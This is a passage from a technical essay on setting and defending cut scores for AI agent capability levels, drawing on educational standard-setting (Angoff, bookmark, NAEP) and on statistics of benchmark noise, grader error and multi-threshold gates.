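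The ranking changed too. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published up to then, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was 32 minutes. METR attributed this to Opus 4.5's flatter curve, which reflected its comparatively good performance on long tasks. Someone who followed only the 80% horizon would have seen no advance, despite the large one at 50%.

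Irregular's 10% threshold would give a third horizon. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, as METR assumes, the two published horizons imply a 10% horizon of roughly 200 hours. The suite then contained only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, so it could hardly confirm that estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of such tasks to 31.

The fitted logistic curve also gives only one task length for each success rate, because it always falls as tasks get longer. The raw results did not always fall. According to a comment under the announcement, Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen.

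### How testing panels choose a cut score

Testing specialists call choosing a threshold "standard setting" and have studied it for decades in school tests and professional licensing. The *Cut Scores Primer* from ETS, a large American testing organisation, lists eight methods. The three below differ in what experts judge.

In the Angoff method, panelists imagine a borderline candidate, one who only just deserves to pass, and estimate the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates is that panelist's cut score, and the average of these scores is the panel's threshold. Suppose three panelists set a threshold for a battery of five agent tasks. One estimates that a borderline agent would solve them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 2.8. The other two panelists' cut scores are 3.4 and 2.5, so the panel's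 threshold is 2.9 tasks out of five, or 58%.

In the bookmark method, panelists receive the questions in a booklet, ordered from easiest to hardest. They place a bookmark at the last question that a borderline candidate would answer correctly with at least a given probability, often two in three. The cut score is the ability at which a candidate has exactly that probability of answering the bookmarked question correctly. As with Irregular's curve, someone has to choose the probability, and the choice usually changes the cut score. Panelists who work with 50% should place their bookmarks further into the booklet, but they can rarely reach the same cut score because difficulty rises in jumps from one question to the next.

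The contrasting-groups method relies on experts' judgments of people instead of questions. Without looking at test scores, experts identify candidates who clearly meet the standard and others who clearly don't. Both groups take the test, and the cut score is the one that best separates them. For agents, the groups could be systems companies have found reliable enough to work alone and systems they have had to withdraw. This requires a record of performance outside the test, which new kinds of agent don't have.

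Panels usually work in rounds, as the US National Academies describe in *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017). After training, panelists make their first estimates alone. They then compare their cut scores with everyone else's, discuss the differences and revise their estimates, usually twice. They also learn what percentage of candidates the cut scores would put in each level. Four levels need three cut scores, so with 100 questions each panelist makes 300 judgements per round. The final average goes to a board, which can change it.

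A cut score made this way has a standard error, the typical distance between this panel's result and the average result of many similar panels. In the five-task example, the standard deviation of the three panelists' totals is 0.46 tasks. Dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of 0.26 tasks, or about 5 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the panelists make their estimates independently. Once they have seen one another's numbers, they may agree partly because they want to conform, so the formula can make the threshold look more certain than it is.

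Placement is still reproducible despite this error, because every assessor uses the published 58%. But an equally qualified panel might have set the threshold at 53%, which would have placed several more agents at the higher level.

### How far panels and methods disagree

Much of the evidence comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US programme that tests samples of pupils and reports how many reach the levels Basic, Proficient and Advanced. In 1992, panels set the cut scores for these levels in mathematics and reading for grades 4, 8 and 12, on a scale from 0 to 500.

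By the final round, the standard deviation of panelists' individual cut scores was between 12.7 and 18.5 points in mathematics and between 7.3 and 17.1 in reading. Pupils' scores in mathematics had a standard deviation of about 40. With a standard deviation of 14, the middle two-thirds of panelists' cut scores span 28 points, roughly the distance between pupils at the 25th and 50th percentiles. Discussion didn't always bring panelists closer together, and in reading their disagreement grew between the first and last rounds for four of the nine cut scores.

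Averages over a whole panel are steadier. The organisers split the panelists into two groups, which followed the same procedure with different halves of the question pool. The standard error of each cut score, half the difference between the two groups' results, ranged from 0.25 points for Proficient in grade 12 mathematics to 8.76 for Advanced in grade 4 reading, where the groups were about 17.5 points apart. The National Academies calculate a 95% interval of 257 to 293 for the grade 4 reading cut score, but add that two groups are too few for a stable estimate. The root mean square of all 18 standard errors, about 4.5 points, is a better guide to the typical error than any single one.

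The largest differences were between types of question. For Basic in grade 4 mathematics, questions marked right or wrong gave a cut score of 210.4, which 61% of pupils reached. Questions that called for a longer answer gave 266.5, which 6% reached. Part of the gap may come from the method, since panelists used Angoff for the right-or-wrong questions and chose samples of borderline pupils' work for the others. But even with Angoff alone, the Basic cut score was 190.8 for multiple-choice questions and 218.3 for short-answer questions. For Proficient in the same grade and subject, these two formats gave almost the same cut score, at 246.7 and 246.9.

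Nobody has definitively explained why the cut scores differ. The Governing Board, which sets NAEP policy, combined them into a weighted average, so the final threshold depends partly on the mix of question types. An agent battery that mixes quick tasks with month-long projects could have the same problem.

In a 1989 review that the National Academies cite, the testing researcher Richard Jaeger compared results from many studies and found little consistency between methods of setting cut scores, even under seemingly identical conditions. However, *Cross Validating Modified Angoff and Bookmark Standard Setting* (2008) describes a 120-question multiple-choice exam for home inspectors, for which separate Angoff and bookmark panels recommended very similar cut scores. That exam may have been an easier case because it had only one question format and the panels could refer to a familiar job.

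### The dispute over NAEP's achievement levels

Evaluators criticised NAEP's first attempt at setting levels, in 1990, so severely that the Governing Board had it redone. *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (Shepard, Glaser and colleagues, 1993) was almost as critical of the 1992 version, and recommended dropping both the Angoff method and the reporting of results by level. It called the method "fundamentally flawed" because it requires judgements that people can hardly make, and the cut scores indefensible because they were inconsistent between question types.

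Shepard and colleagues also thought the levels were too high. Education Week (1993) reported that they compared NAEP with other evidence, including Kentucky's statewide tests, and that in all but one case the other source placed more pupils at each level. The Board had lowered the mathematics cut scores by one standard error, and Shepard and colleagues objected to this too, because it implied a precision the cut scores didn't have.

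Defenders of the levels replied that the Angoff procedure was commonly used and that the critics had ignored data in its favour. The contractor that ran the panels checked whether pupils at each cut score performed on individual questions as the panelists expected, and found a match for 514 of 619 questions, or 83%. Panelists could evidently tell which questions were harder, but this doesn't show that they put the borderline in the right place, since a panelist can rank every question correctly and still expect too much of pupils on all of them.

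In 2001 Mark Reckase, who helped conduct the panels, disputed the charge that the task was impossible. He argued that teachers and members of the public do complex mental tasks every day, and that these panelists had relevant experience, thorough training and confidence in their own work. He saw no solid evidence that they had failed. But confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, and Reckase didn't explain in his reply why the same panelists should expect so much more on one type of question than on another.

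The defenders' best argument is that a standard is a policy. On this view, now widely accepted among testing specialists, a panel has no true cut score to discover, so its choice can be unwise but not incorrect. This answers the complaint that 210 is the wrong number, but it doesn't resolve the inconsistency. The policy is hardly definite if either 61% or 6% of pupils satisfy it, depending on the format of the questions.

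Congress decided in 1994 that the levels should be used only on a trial basis until an evaluation found them "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". In *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (1999), the National Research Council called the process fundamentally flawed and recommended replacing it. Its main evidence was the 1996 science test. The grade 8 panelists lost confidence in their own result, met again and lowered their cut scores. A committee of the Governing Board then compared the results with international tests and advanced high-school exams, and reset seven of the nine cut scores by its own judgement. As many as 40 of about 190 questions per grade moved to a different level. The Council took these changes to mean that the Board itself no longer trusted its method.

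Two decades after the first levels were set, NAEP Validity Studies' *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* noted that improved methods still occasionally gave "unreasonable" results, as with the 2009 science test. It also reported defenders' argument that the levels gave NAEP standards it had lacked.

In their 2017 evaluation, the National Academies found the 1992 process well documented and in line with the knowledge of its time. They also found considerable variability among panelists, and concluded that the Board had published results before resolving the inconsistencies. Yet they advised against new cut scores for the time being, because a change would interrupt a 24-year record of progress. They preferred to revise the descriptions of the levels, and to drop the word "trial" once the descriptions, questions and cut scores matched.

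The Board took this as support. NAESP's *National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels*, an announcement on the website of a school principals' association, quotes the Board as seeing the levels' value "solidified". That is a generous reading of an evaluation that left many questions about the cut scores open. Keeping an old threshold to preserve a trend is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the threshold was set in the right place.

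### Defending a number where nothing changes abruptly

An agent with a planning score of 0.71 is hardly different from one with 0.69. No natural break supports a threshold of 0.70, so the most convincing way to justify it is by the decision that the level will inform. The National Academies point out that when someone is called proficient, the obvious question is "for what?" For a medical licence, the answer is treating patients. There is an answer for an agent threshold if, for example, companies have found that agents above it rarely need a person to step in on a certain kind of work, or if a threat model shows that agents below it can't complete any route to an attack.

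The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) ask for this kind of evidence where feasible. They also ask test makers to document how they set a cut score and to report the measurement error near it. For a scale of agent capability, adequate documentation would include who chose the number, what alternatives they considered and whether they already knew which products would pass. The last point is especially important because panelists who see the consequences of a threshold may work for a company that gains or loses by it.

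Repeating the procedure also tests the threshold. If a second panel or another method would put a threshold of 0.50 anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, the paper can publish that range and list the agents that change level within it. For example, a memory threshold of 0.52 would have kept Chojecki's Self-Improving agent out of AAI-2. If no known agent scores in that range, the choice of threshold within it doesn't affect any agent's level yet, though it may when new agents appear.

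Such checks still leave the thresholds partly arbitrary. Gene Glass, an early critic of cut scores, concluded in 1978 that every cut score is arbitrary or rests on arbitrary premises. He thought people could still set them, but that "less arbitrariness is safer". By that standard, publishing both the 50% and the 80% horizon, as METR does, is safer than publishing either alone, because readers can see how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

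## Measurement error near a single threshold

How often an unchanged agent passes one assessment and fails the next depends on how many standard errors its true score is from the threshold.

### The chance of passing

Write *T* for the agent's true score, *c* for the threshold and SE for the standard error. If repeated assessments give scores that follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), each measured score equals *T* + SE × *Z*, where *Z* is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent passes when this sum is at least *c*, which means that *Z* is at least (*c* − *T*)/SE. Because the curve is symmetrical,

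P(pass) = Φ((*T* − *c*)/SE),

where Φ(*z*), the normal distribution function, is the share of the curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose an agent with a true score of 52% is tested on 100 independent tasks, with a threshold of 50%. The standard error is 5.0 percentage points, so the agent's true score is 0.4 standard errors above the threshold and the agent passes about 66% of the time. With a true score of 60%, it would be 2.04 standard errors above the threshold and pass about 98% of the time.

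The bell curve is an approximation, since an agent can only solve a whole number of tasks. An exact calculation gives the 52% agent a 69% chance of solving at least 50 tasks and a 62% chance of solving more than 50. The difference is the 7% of assessments in which it solves exactly 50, so a gate worded "at least 50%" is noticeably easier to pass than one worded "above 50%".

### Accuracy and consistency

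*Classification accuracy* is the probability that a placement matches the level the true score would give. It equals the agent's chance of passing, *p*, if the agent belongs above the threshold, and 1 − *p* if it belongs below.

*Classification consistency* is the probability that two independent assessments give the same level. If each assessment passes the agent with probability *p*, both pass it with probability *p*² and both fail it with probability (1 − *p*)², so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For the 52% agent this is 0.66² + 0.34², or about 55%, only slightly above the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

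| True score | Chance of passing with 100 tasks | Accuracy | Consistency | Tasks needed for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 84% | 73% | 270 |
| 48% | 34% | 66% | 55% | 1,700 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 52% | 66% | 66% | 55% | 1,700 |
| 55% | 84% | 84% | 73% | 270 |
| 60% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 65 |

The last column follows from the same formula. Φ reaches 95% at 1.645, so the agent must be 1.645 standard errors from the threshold, which takes

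*n* = 1.645² × *T*(1 − *T*) / (*T* − *c*)²

tasks. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of tasks. Agreement is harder to achieve than accuracy, because two assessments have to come out the same way. For the 52% agent, 95% consistency takes about 2,400 tasks.

A single consistency figure for a whole scale is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the agents' true scores. If a third of the agents have a true score of 52%, a third 60% and a third 75%, two assessments of 100 tasks each will agree on an agent's level about 84% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time for agents in the first group.

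### New tasks or more runs

The figures above assume that every assessment draws new tasks and runs each one once. An assessor who wants a smaller standard error can add tasks or repeat the ones already in the battery, and the two have different effects. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive a formula that separates them. With *M* tasks drawn at random and *N* runs of each,

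SE² = (τ² + *w*/*N*) / *M*.

Here τ² is the variance of the agent's chance of success across tasks, and *w* is the average variance of a single run on one task. Adding tasks reduces every term, including *w*/*N*, which is the only term that extra runs reduce.

Suppose a large pool has the same mix of tasks as the earlier example: the agent always solves 40% of them, never solves 36%, and solves the other 24% half the time. Then τ² is about 0.19 and *w* is 0.06. The threshold is still 50%, and the fixed batteries in this table contain the three kinds of task in the same proportions as the pool.

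| Assessment | SE with new tasks each time | Chance of passing | SE with the same tasks each time | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 5.0 points | 66% | 2.4 points | 79% |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 4.4 points | 67% | 0.8 points | 99% |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1.6 points | 90% | 0.8 points | 99% |

Running a fixed battery ten times makes the placement almost perfectly reproducible. If each assessor draws new tasks, ten runs improve reproducibility by about one percentage point.

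This makes a fixed battery attractive, but the battery is a random draw from the pool. Across batteries of 100 tasks, the agent's true score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points around 52%. Its true score would be below 50% on about a third of these batteries, and everyone who used one of them would agree on the lower level, however many runs they did.

Whether the choice of questions counts as measurement error depends on what the level means. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts error bars from repeated runs alone when only the specific questions count, as in a driving test with a published question list, or when the problems are important in themselves. Most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability, so Wang treats the choice of questions as a source of error too and criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of agents' work on the command line, for leaving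 it out. The objection applies fully to levels, because "self-improving AI" or "expert" describes much more than performance on 100 listed tasks.

*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark with 480 tasks and eight runs per task, estimates measurement error correctly. It averages the runs of each task, then draws 480 tasks at random from its list, with repeats allowed. It makes 10,000 such draws and calculates the score for each. The spread of those scores reflects both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs.

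Treating repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks can greatly understate the standard error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average score of 48.3%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5. With a threshold of 43%, the agent's score would be about two standard errors above the threshold using the pooled figure, but only 0.7 above using the correct one.

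### Why comparing two agents is easier

Much of the advice on noisy benchmarks is about comparing two models, which is often easier than establishing whether either one meets a threshold. Two models that take the same test tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels when an assessor subtracts one score from the other. Wang's example is HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. For two models near 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6 points if the assessor ignores the shared questions, but only 1 to 2 points after matching the questions and averaging over repeated answers. A threshold is a constant, so subtracting it from a score cancels none of the error. One model's score still has a standard error of up to 4 points, and averaging over repeated answers removes only part of it.

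Milletarì and Kundu's results from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, show the same contrast. They compared a Qwen model before and after additional training in five settings, such as retail and banking support, with about 100 tasks each. In car insurance, the model's score rose from 47.9% to 56.5%, and they report a standard error of 1.1 points for this gain. The improvement is clear, but the two scores have standard errors of 3.2 and 4.0 points, so both are less than two standard errors from a 50% threshold. Six of the ten scores in their comparison are that close to 50%.

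### Tasks that share a source

One hundred tasks on ten websites provide less information than one hundred tasks on a hundred websites, because an agent that can't handle a site's login page will fail every task behind it. If each source, such as a website, supplies *m* tasks, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With ten tasks per website and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The standard error for the 52% agent rises from 5.0 to 8.4 points, and 95% accuracy requires about 4,700 tasks instead of 1,700.

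Qiu (2026) tested this formula on real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The first test used GSM-Symbolic, in which each school mathematics problem is a template with many variants that differ in details such as the numbers. Qiu had a small language model answer each variant 64 times, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each set had one variant from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten variants from each of ten templates. A model ten points above a gate would pass almost every time with 100 templates but only 86% of the time with ten, and two assessments with ten templates would agree 76% of the time.

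The share of ordinary error bars that contained the right score fell from 99% to 51%, but the bars stayed about as wide as before, so they didn't reveal the problem.

The correlation was about 0.74 for these templates but usually much lower for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used public results from 129 submitted systems and found that repositories typically explained only about 3% of the variance. Scores on 40 tasks drawn at random had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, it was 9.0 points, about the same as with 26 random tasks. Clustering added a modest amount of error in this benchmark, but the small number of tasks added much more.

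A protocol can remove some of this error by fixing the mix of tasks. In a third test, Qiu divided the mathematics problems of MATH-500 into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only 58% of the time when each draw took every problem from 12 of the groups, but 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix. An agent battery that always takes the same number of tasks from each family avoids the error caused by a changing mix of families, but some error may remain within a family because its tasks may share a website or a codebase.

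### How much repeated runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest experiment on run-to-run variation in agents. The researchers tested three language models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions) and at two temperatures (settings that control how much chance goes into the model's choice of words). They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

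The same agent's best and worst scores over ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, didn't help because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. One searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

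None of the twelve combinations scored close to 50%, so a gate there would have given each one the same result on every run. A gate at 30% would have given inconsistent results for the model DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 31.4% in one of the scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, but scored 28.8% on its worst run. The formula gives it a 92% chance of passing the 30% gate on a single run.

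At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an agent's true score must be about 2.5 points from a threshold for a single run to place it on the correct side 95% of the time. If the true score is only one point away, the same accuracy requires averaging seven runs. For comparison, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes nine runs of each.

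Eleven of the twelve sets of scores also passed a test of whether they followed a bell curve. This gives the formula some support, although a test on ten values can detect only large departures from the curve.

The spread is low partly because the benchmark is large. With only 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would rise from 1.5 points to 3.4. Results on a single task can differ widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. In one of Chojecki's five-task families, a difference that large would change the average quality by 0.14, which could determine whether the family counts as covered.

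The table below compares these spreads with the distance from a gate at which one assessment places an agent correctly 95% of the time.

| What varies | Test | Standard deviation of the score | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | SWE-bench Verified, 500 fixed tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 1.2 to 3.0 points |
| Tasks and runs | Thinkingbox, about 100 tasks per setting (Milletarì and Kundu) | 3.0 to 4.2 points | 4.9 to 6.9 points |
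| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 40 random tasks (Qiu) | 7.1 points | 12 points |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 20 tasks from each of two repositories (Qiu) | 9.0 points | 15 points |

### Computers and graders

An agent's score also depends on the machines it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. From the strictest setting to the most generous, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

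Most of the rise came after resources passed three times the recommended amount, when the model could install large software packages and use memory-intensive methods that had been impossible before. Increases up to that point reduced crashes but didn't clearly change the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. In a similar test on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

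A stated resource limit removes most of this variation between assessors, because they all test the agent under the same conditions. Without one, two laboratories could be measuring different true scores. Suppose an agent's true score is 52% at a laboratory that allows unlimited memory and 46% at one that sets strict limits. On 100 tasks, it would pass a 50% threshold 66% of the time at the first laboratory and 21% of the time at the second. The two would agree only 41% of the time, less often than if each decided by coin toss, and adding tasks would make them disagree more often.

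Some variation remains even with identical settings. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they didn't measure the effect. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, infrastructure trouble also meant that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The loss hardly changes the standard error, but near a threshold it matters how an assessor treats the missing tasks. An agent that solves 248 of 477 scores 52%, or 49.6% if the other 23 count as failures.

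Language models often grade the work too, especially when a task has no automatic check. Their random error can be small. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that the system graded 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart, and the largest difference was 2 marks. The correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.96, on a measure that also penalises a general shift up or down. But the grader agreed with itself more closely than with a human examiner, and repeated grading doesn't reveal errors that it makes every time.

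In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured how often an LLM judge makes mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against lists of ten points each, with the correct verdicts known in advance. It was wrong on 4.7% of its verdicts, nearly always because it accepted a point that was missing from the answer. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

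If a grader made errors at these rates on agent tasks, an agent that completed 48% of them would get credit for about 53%. It would pass a 50% threshold 75% of the time with 100 tasks and almost always with 1,700, so adding tasks would make the result more consistent but also more often wrong.

A grader may also favour a particular agent, for example because of that agent's writing style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that this error shrinks only with more graders, not with more tasks.

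### Small batteries and high thresholds

The normal approximation works well for 100 tasks and scores near 50%. It works much less well for small task batteries and for thresholds near 0 or 100%, which are common at the top of capability ladders. For example, an agent needs 0.90 on three axes to enter AAI-4.

Suppose an agent with a true score of 88% is tested on 20 tasks and must solve at least 18, or 90%, to pass the gate. The formula gives it a 39% chance of passing. The exact probability is 56%, so the agent is more likely than not to enter a level it doesn't belong to. It also has an 8% chance of solving all 20 tasks. If it does, the estimated standard error is zero, because the usual estimate uses the measured score in place of the true one. This would imply that the assessor knew the true score exactly.

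Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show how common such errors are in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent results tend to follow a bell curve. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions for models with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. When questions came in groups, the usual correction for clustering didn't fix the problem in small tests.

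One recommendation for independent questions is to use a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is almost as easy to compute as the normal one, and its width is never zero. For 52 solved tasks out of 100, the two are nearly identical, at about 42% to 62%. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, so a perfect result on 20 tasks is not enough to show that an agent's true score is above 90%.

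### Estimating consistency from a single test

The direct way to measure consistency is to assess the same agents twice. Testing specialists can rarely do this with people, who remember the questions and get tired, so they have developed methods that need only one test. Samuel Livingston and Charles Lewis published the best-known one in 1995. It works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the test's reliability, the share of the variation in candidates' scores that comes from differences in their true scores.
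2. Calculate how many equal, independent questions would give a test with this reliability.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a form of the beta distribution, to the true scores of all candidates.
4. For each true score, use the binomial distribution to calculate how likely each measured score is.
5. Add up how often measured and true scores fall on the same side of the threshold (accuracy), and how often two independent measured scores do (consistency).

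Lawrence Rudner's method, from the early 2000s, starts with each candidate's estimated ability and its standard error, both taken from a statistical model. It then uses the normal curve to calculate the chance that the candidate's true ability is on the same side of the threshold as the estimate, and averages these chances over all candidates.

Both methods use a group of candidates, and the choice of group affects the result. Suppose an agent has a measured score of 52%, with a standard error of 5 points. If nothing is known about other agents, the chance that its true score is above 50% is about 66%. But if agents' true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 20 points, a score of 52% is more likely to be partly good luck, and the chance drops to 56%. With a mean of 70%, the chance is 74%. An evaluator therefore needs results from many agents on the same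 battery, and has to decide which agents belong in the group, since including weak models from two years ago would lower the mean.

The methods also can't detect a grader's consistent errors. Zhu applied a simplified version of Livingston and Lewis's method to the exam answers, with a pass mark of five points out of ten. It estimated an accuracy of 81% for the grader's scores and 78% for the correct scores, even though the correct scores contained no grading errors. When Zhu compared the grader's decisions directly with the correct ones, 93% matched. The method estimates whether an answer would still pass with a different list of points, so it treats even a perfect list of verdicts as a small sample. Measuring the grader's error requires correct verdicts for at least some of the work.

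High reliability alone isn't evidence of accurate placement. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that the benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, with coefficients between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 is perfect. But a benchmark would have a coefficient of 0.94 if the true scores of different agents had a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured score had a standard error of 5. With that same standard error, the 52% agent had a consistency of 55%.

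Wang notes that language models, unlike pupils, can retake a test without remembering it. An evaluator can therefore run part of the battery twice on an agent to estimate the variation between runs, and use the differences between tasks to estimate the rest of the measurement error. This requires results for each task and run instead of a single total, labels for tasks that share a source, and a sample of grades checked by people.

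A small trial before the full assessment can provide these estimates. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running one, then projecting the standard error for different numbers of tasks, prompts and repetitions. For the agent that solves 24% of its tasks half the time, a standard error of 2 points requires 624 tasks run once each or 504 tasks run five times each. The second plan needs about four times as many runs, so it makes sense only if writing a task costs much more than running it.

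## Levels that require several thresholds at once

An agent must meet nine axis thresholds in the same assessment to reach AAI-2. A single score that falls below its threshold by chance will keep it out, so the risk of a wrong placement depends on both the error in each score and how the scale combines the thresholds.

### "And", "or" and "mean"

Under a *conjunctive rule*, an agent must meet every threshold. Under a *compensatory rule*, the assessor compares a total or an average with one threshold, so strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. Under an *any-one-of rule*, an agent must meet at least one threshold. McBee, Peters and Waterman, who studied how schools combine several tests to identify gifted pupils, call these the "and", "mean" and "or" rules.

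Suppose a gate has nine axes with independent errors of equal size, and an agent's true score is one standard error above the threshold on every axis. By the formula for a single threshold, it clears each one 84% of the time, but it clears all nine only 21% of the time. An any-one-of rule errs in the other direction, since an agent one standard error below all nine thresholds would meet at least one of them 79% of the time. A compensatory rule that averages the nine scores places both agents correctly 99.9% of the time, because averaging cuts the standard error to a third and so puts each agent's average three standard errors from the threshold.

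A conjunctive gate is not this strict for every agent that should fail. An agent that falls short by one standard error on memory, but is far above the other eight thresholds, passes 16% of the time, the same as if memory were the only axis. *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* (2019), which compares such rules for judging new treatments, checks each rule's false positives in the case least favourable to it. For a conjunctive gate, that case is an agent just below one threshold and far above the rest, which passes almost half the time however many axes the gate has.

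### One agent and nine thresholds

Chojecki's hypothetical Self-Improving agent clears all nine AAI-2 axis thresholds, some narrowly. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the agent's printed scores are its true scores and that errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Axis | True score | Threshold | Chance of passing, standard error 0.03 | Chance of passing, standard error 0.01 |
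|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.68 | 0.60 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Generality | 0.36 | 0.30 | 97.7% | 100% |
| Planning | 0.54 | 0.50 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Memory | 0.51 | 0.50 | 63.1% | 84.1% |
| Tool economy | 0.63 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Self-revision | 0.27 | above 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Sociality | 0.23 | 0.20 | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| World-model fidelity | 0.61 | 0.60 | 63.1% | 84.1% |
| Economic throughput | 0.42 | 0.40 | 74.8% | 97.7% |
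| All nine (product) | | | 22% | 69% |

By assumption, this agent's true scores meet every axis threshold for AAI-2, but with a standard error of 0.03, its measured scores miss at least one threshold in 78% of assessments. Memory and world-model fidelity contribute most to these failures, but other axes contribute too. If the agent's true scores on these two axes were 0.55 and 0.65, it would still meet all the axis thresholds only half the time. The full gate also requires a positive κ for seven days and the maintenance check, so the chance of entering AAI-2 can only be lower than the chance of meeting the axis thresholds.

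Two independent assessments agree about 66% of the time when the standard error is 0.03, but only 57% of the time when it is 0.01. The larger error makes placements more consistent, even though they are more often wrong, because both assessments usually exclude the agent from the level.

Both error sizes are assumptions. If an axis score near 0.50 were simply the share of independent tasks solved, a standard error of 0.03 would require about 280 tasks and 0.01 would require 2,500. Rescaling can raise these numbers. For example, anchors at 0.40 and 0.90 double every error in the raw statistic, so an axis error of 0.03 would require about 1,100 tasks. For this agent to have a 95% chance of clearing all nine thresholds, the standard error would have to be about 0.005, which would require 10,000 tasks per axis even without rescaling.

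The errors are unlikely to be independent, since Chojecki calculates several axes from the same runs. A server failure that cuts a run short can lower autonomy, planning and economic throughput together. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the 22% chance rises to about 40%. With perfect correlation, it rises to 63%, the chance of clearing the closest threshold alone. Some errors may also be negatively correlated, which could push the chance below 22%. For example, a run with more actions raises the autonomy score but usually costs more, which lowers throughput.

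Correlated errors also make agents that fall short of the thresholds more likely to pass. An agent whose true scores are one standard error below all nine thresholds has almost no chance of passing if its errors are independent, but a 16% chance if they are perfectly correlated.

### The same data, read from the lower end

Chojecki does not specify whether an estimate or the lower end of its interval must meet the threshold, so the same scores can give Self-Improving different placements. If an assessment gives exactly the scores in the table, the agent passes all nine axes when judged by its estimates. The lower end of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, so with a standard error of 0.03 the agent fails on planning, memory, sociality, world-model fidelity and economic throughput. With 0.01 it still fails on memory and world-model fidelity. In either case, the agent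 has no level if AAI-1's ban on self-revision applies strictly.

When assessments with a standard error of 0.01 are repeated, all nine estimates clear their thresholds 69% of the time, while the lower ends of all nine intervals do so about 1% of the time.

### More thresholds, more narrow passes

Each added threshold also gives agents another score that can be borderline. Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, examined this for a population of test-takers instead of one candidate assessed repeatedly. In their example, people pass if they score higher than one standard deviation below the average on every scale, and anyone within 0.2 standard deviations of the boundary counts as unreliably classified. That group is about 9% of people with one scale, 16% with two uncorrelated scales, and 10% with two scales correlated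 at 0.85.

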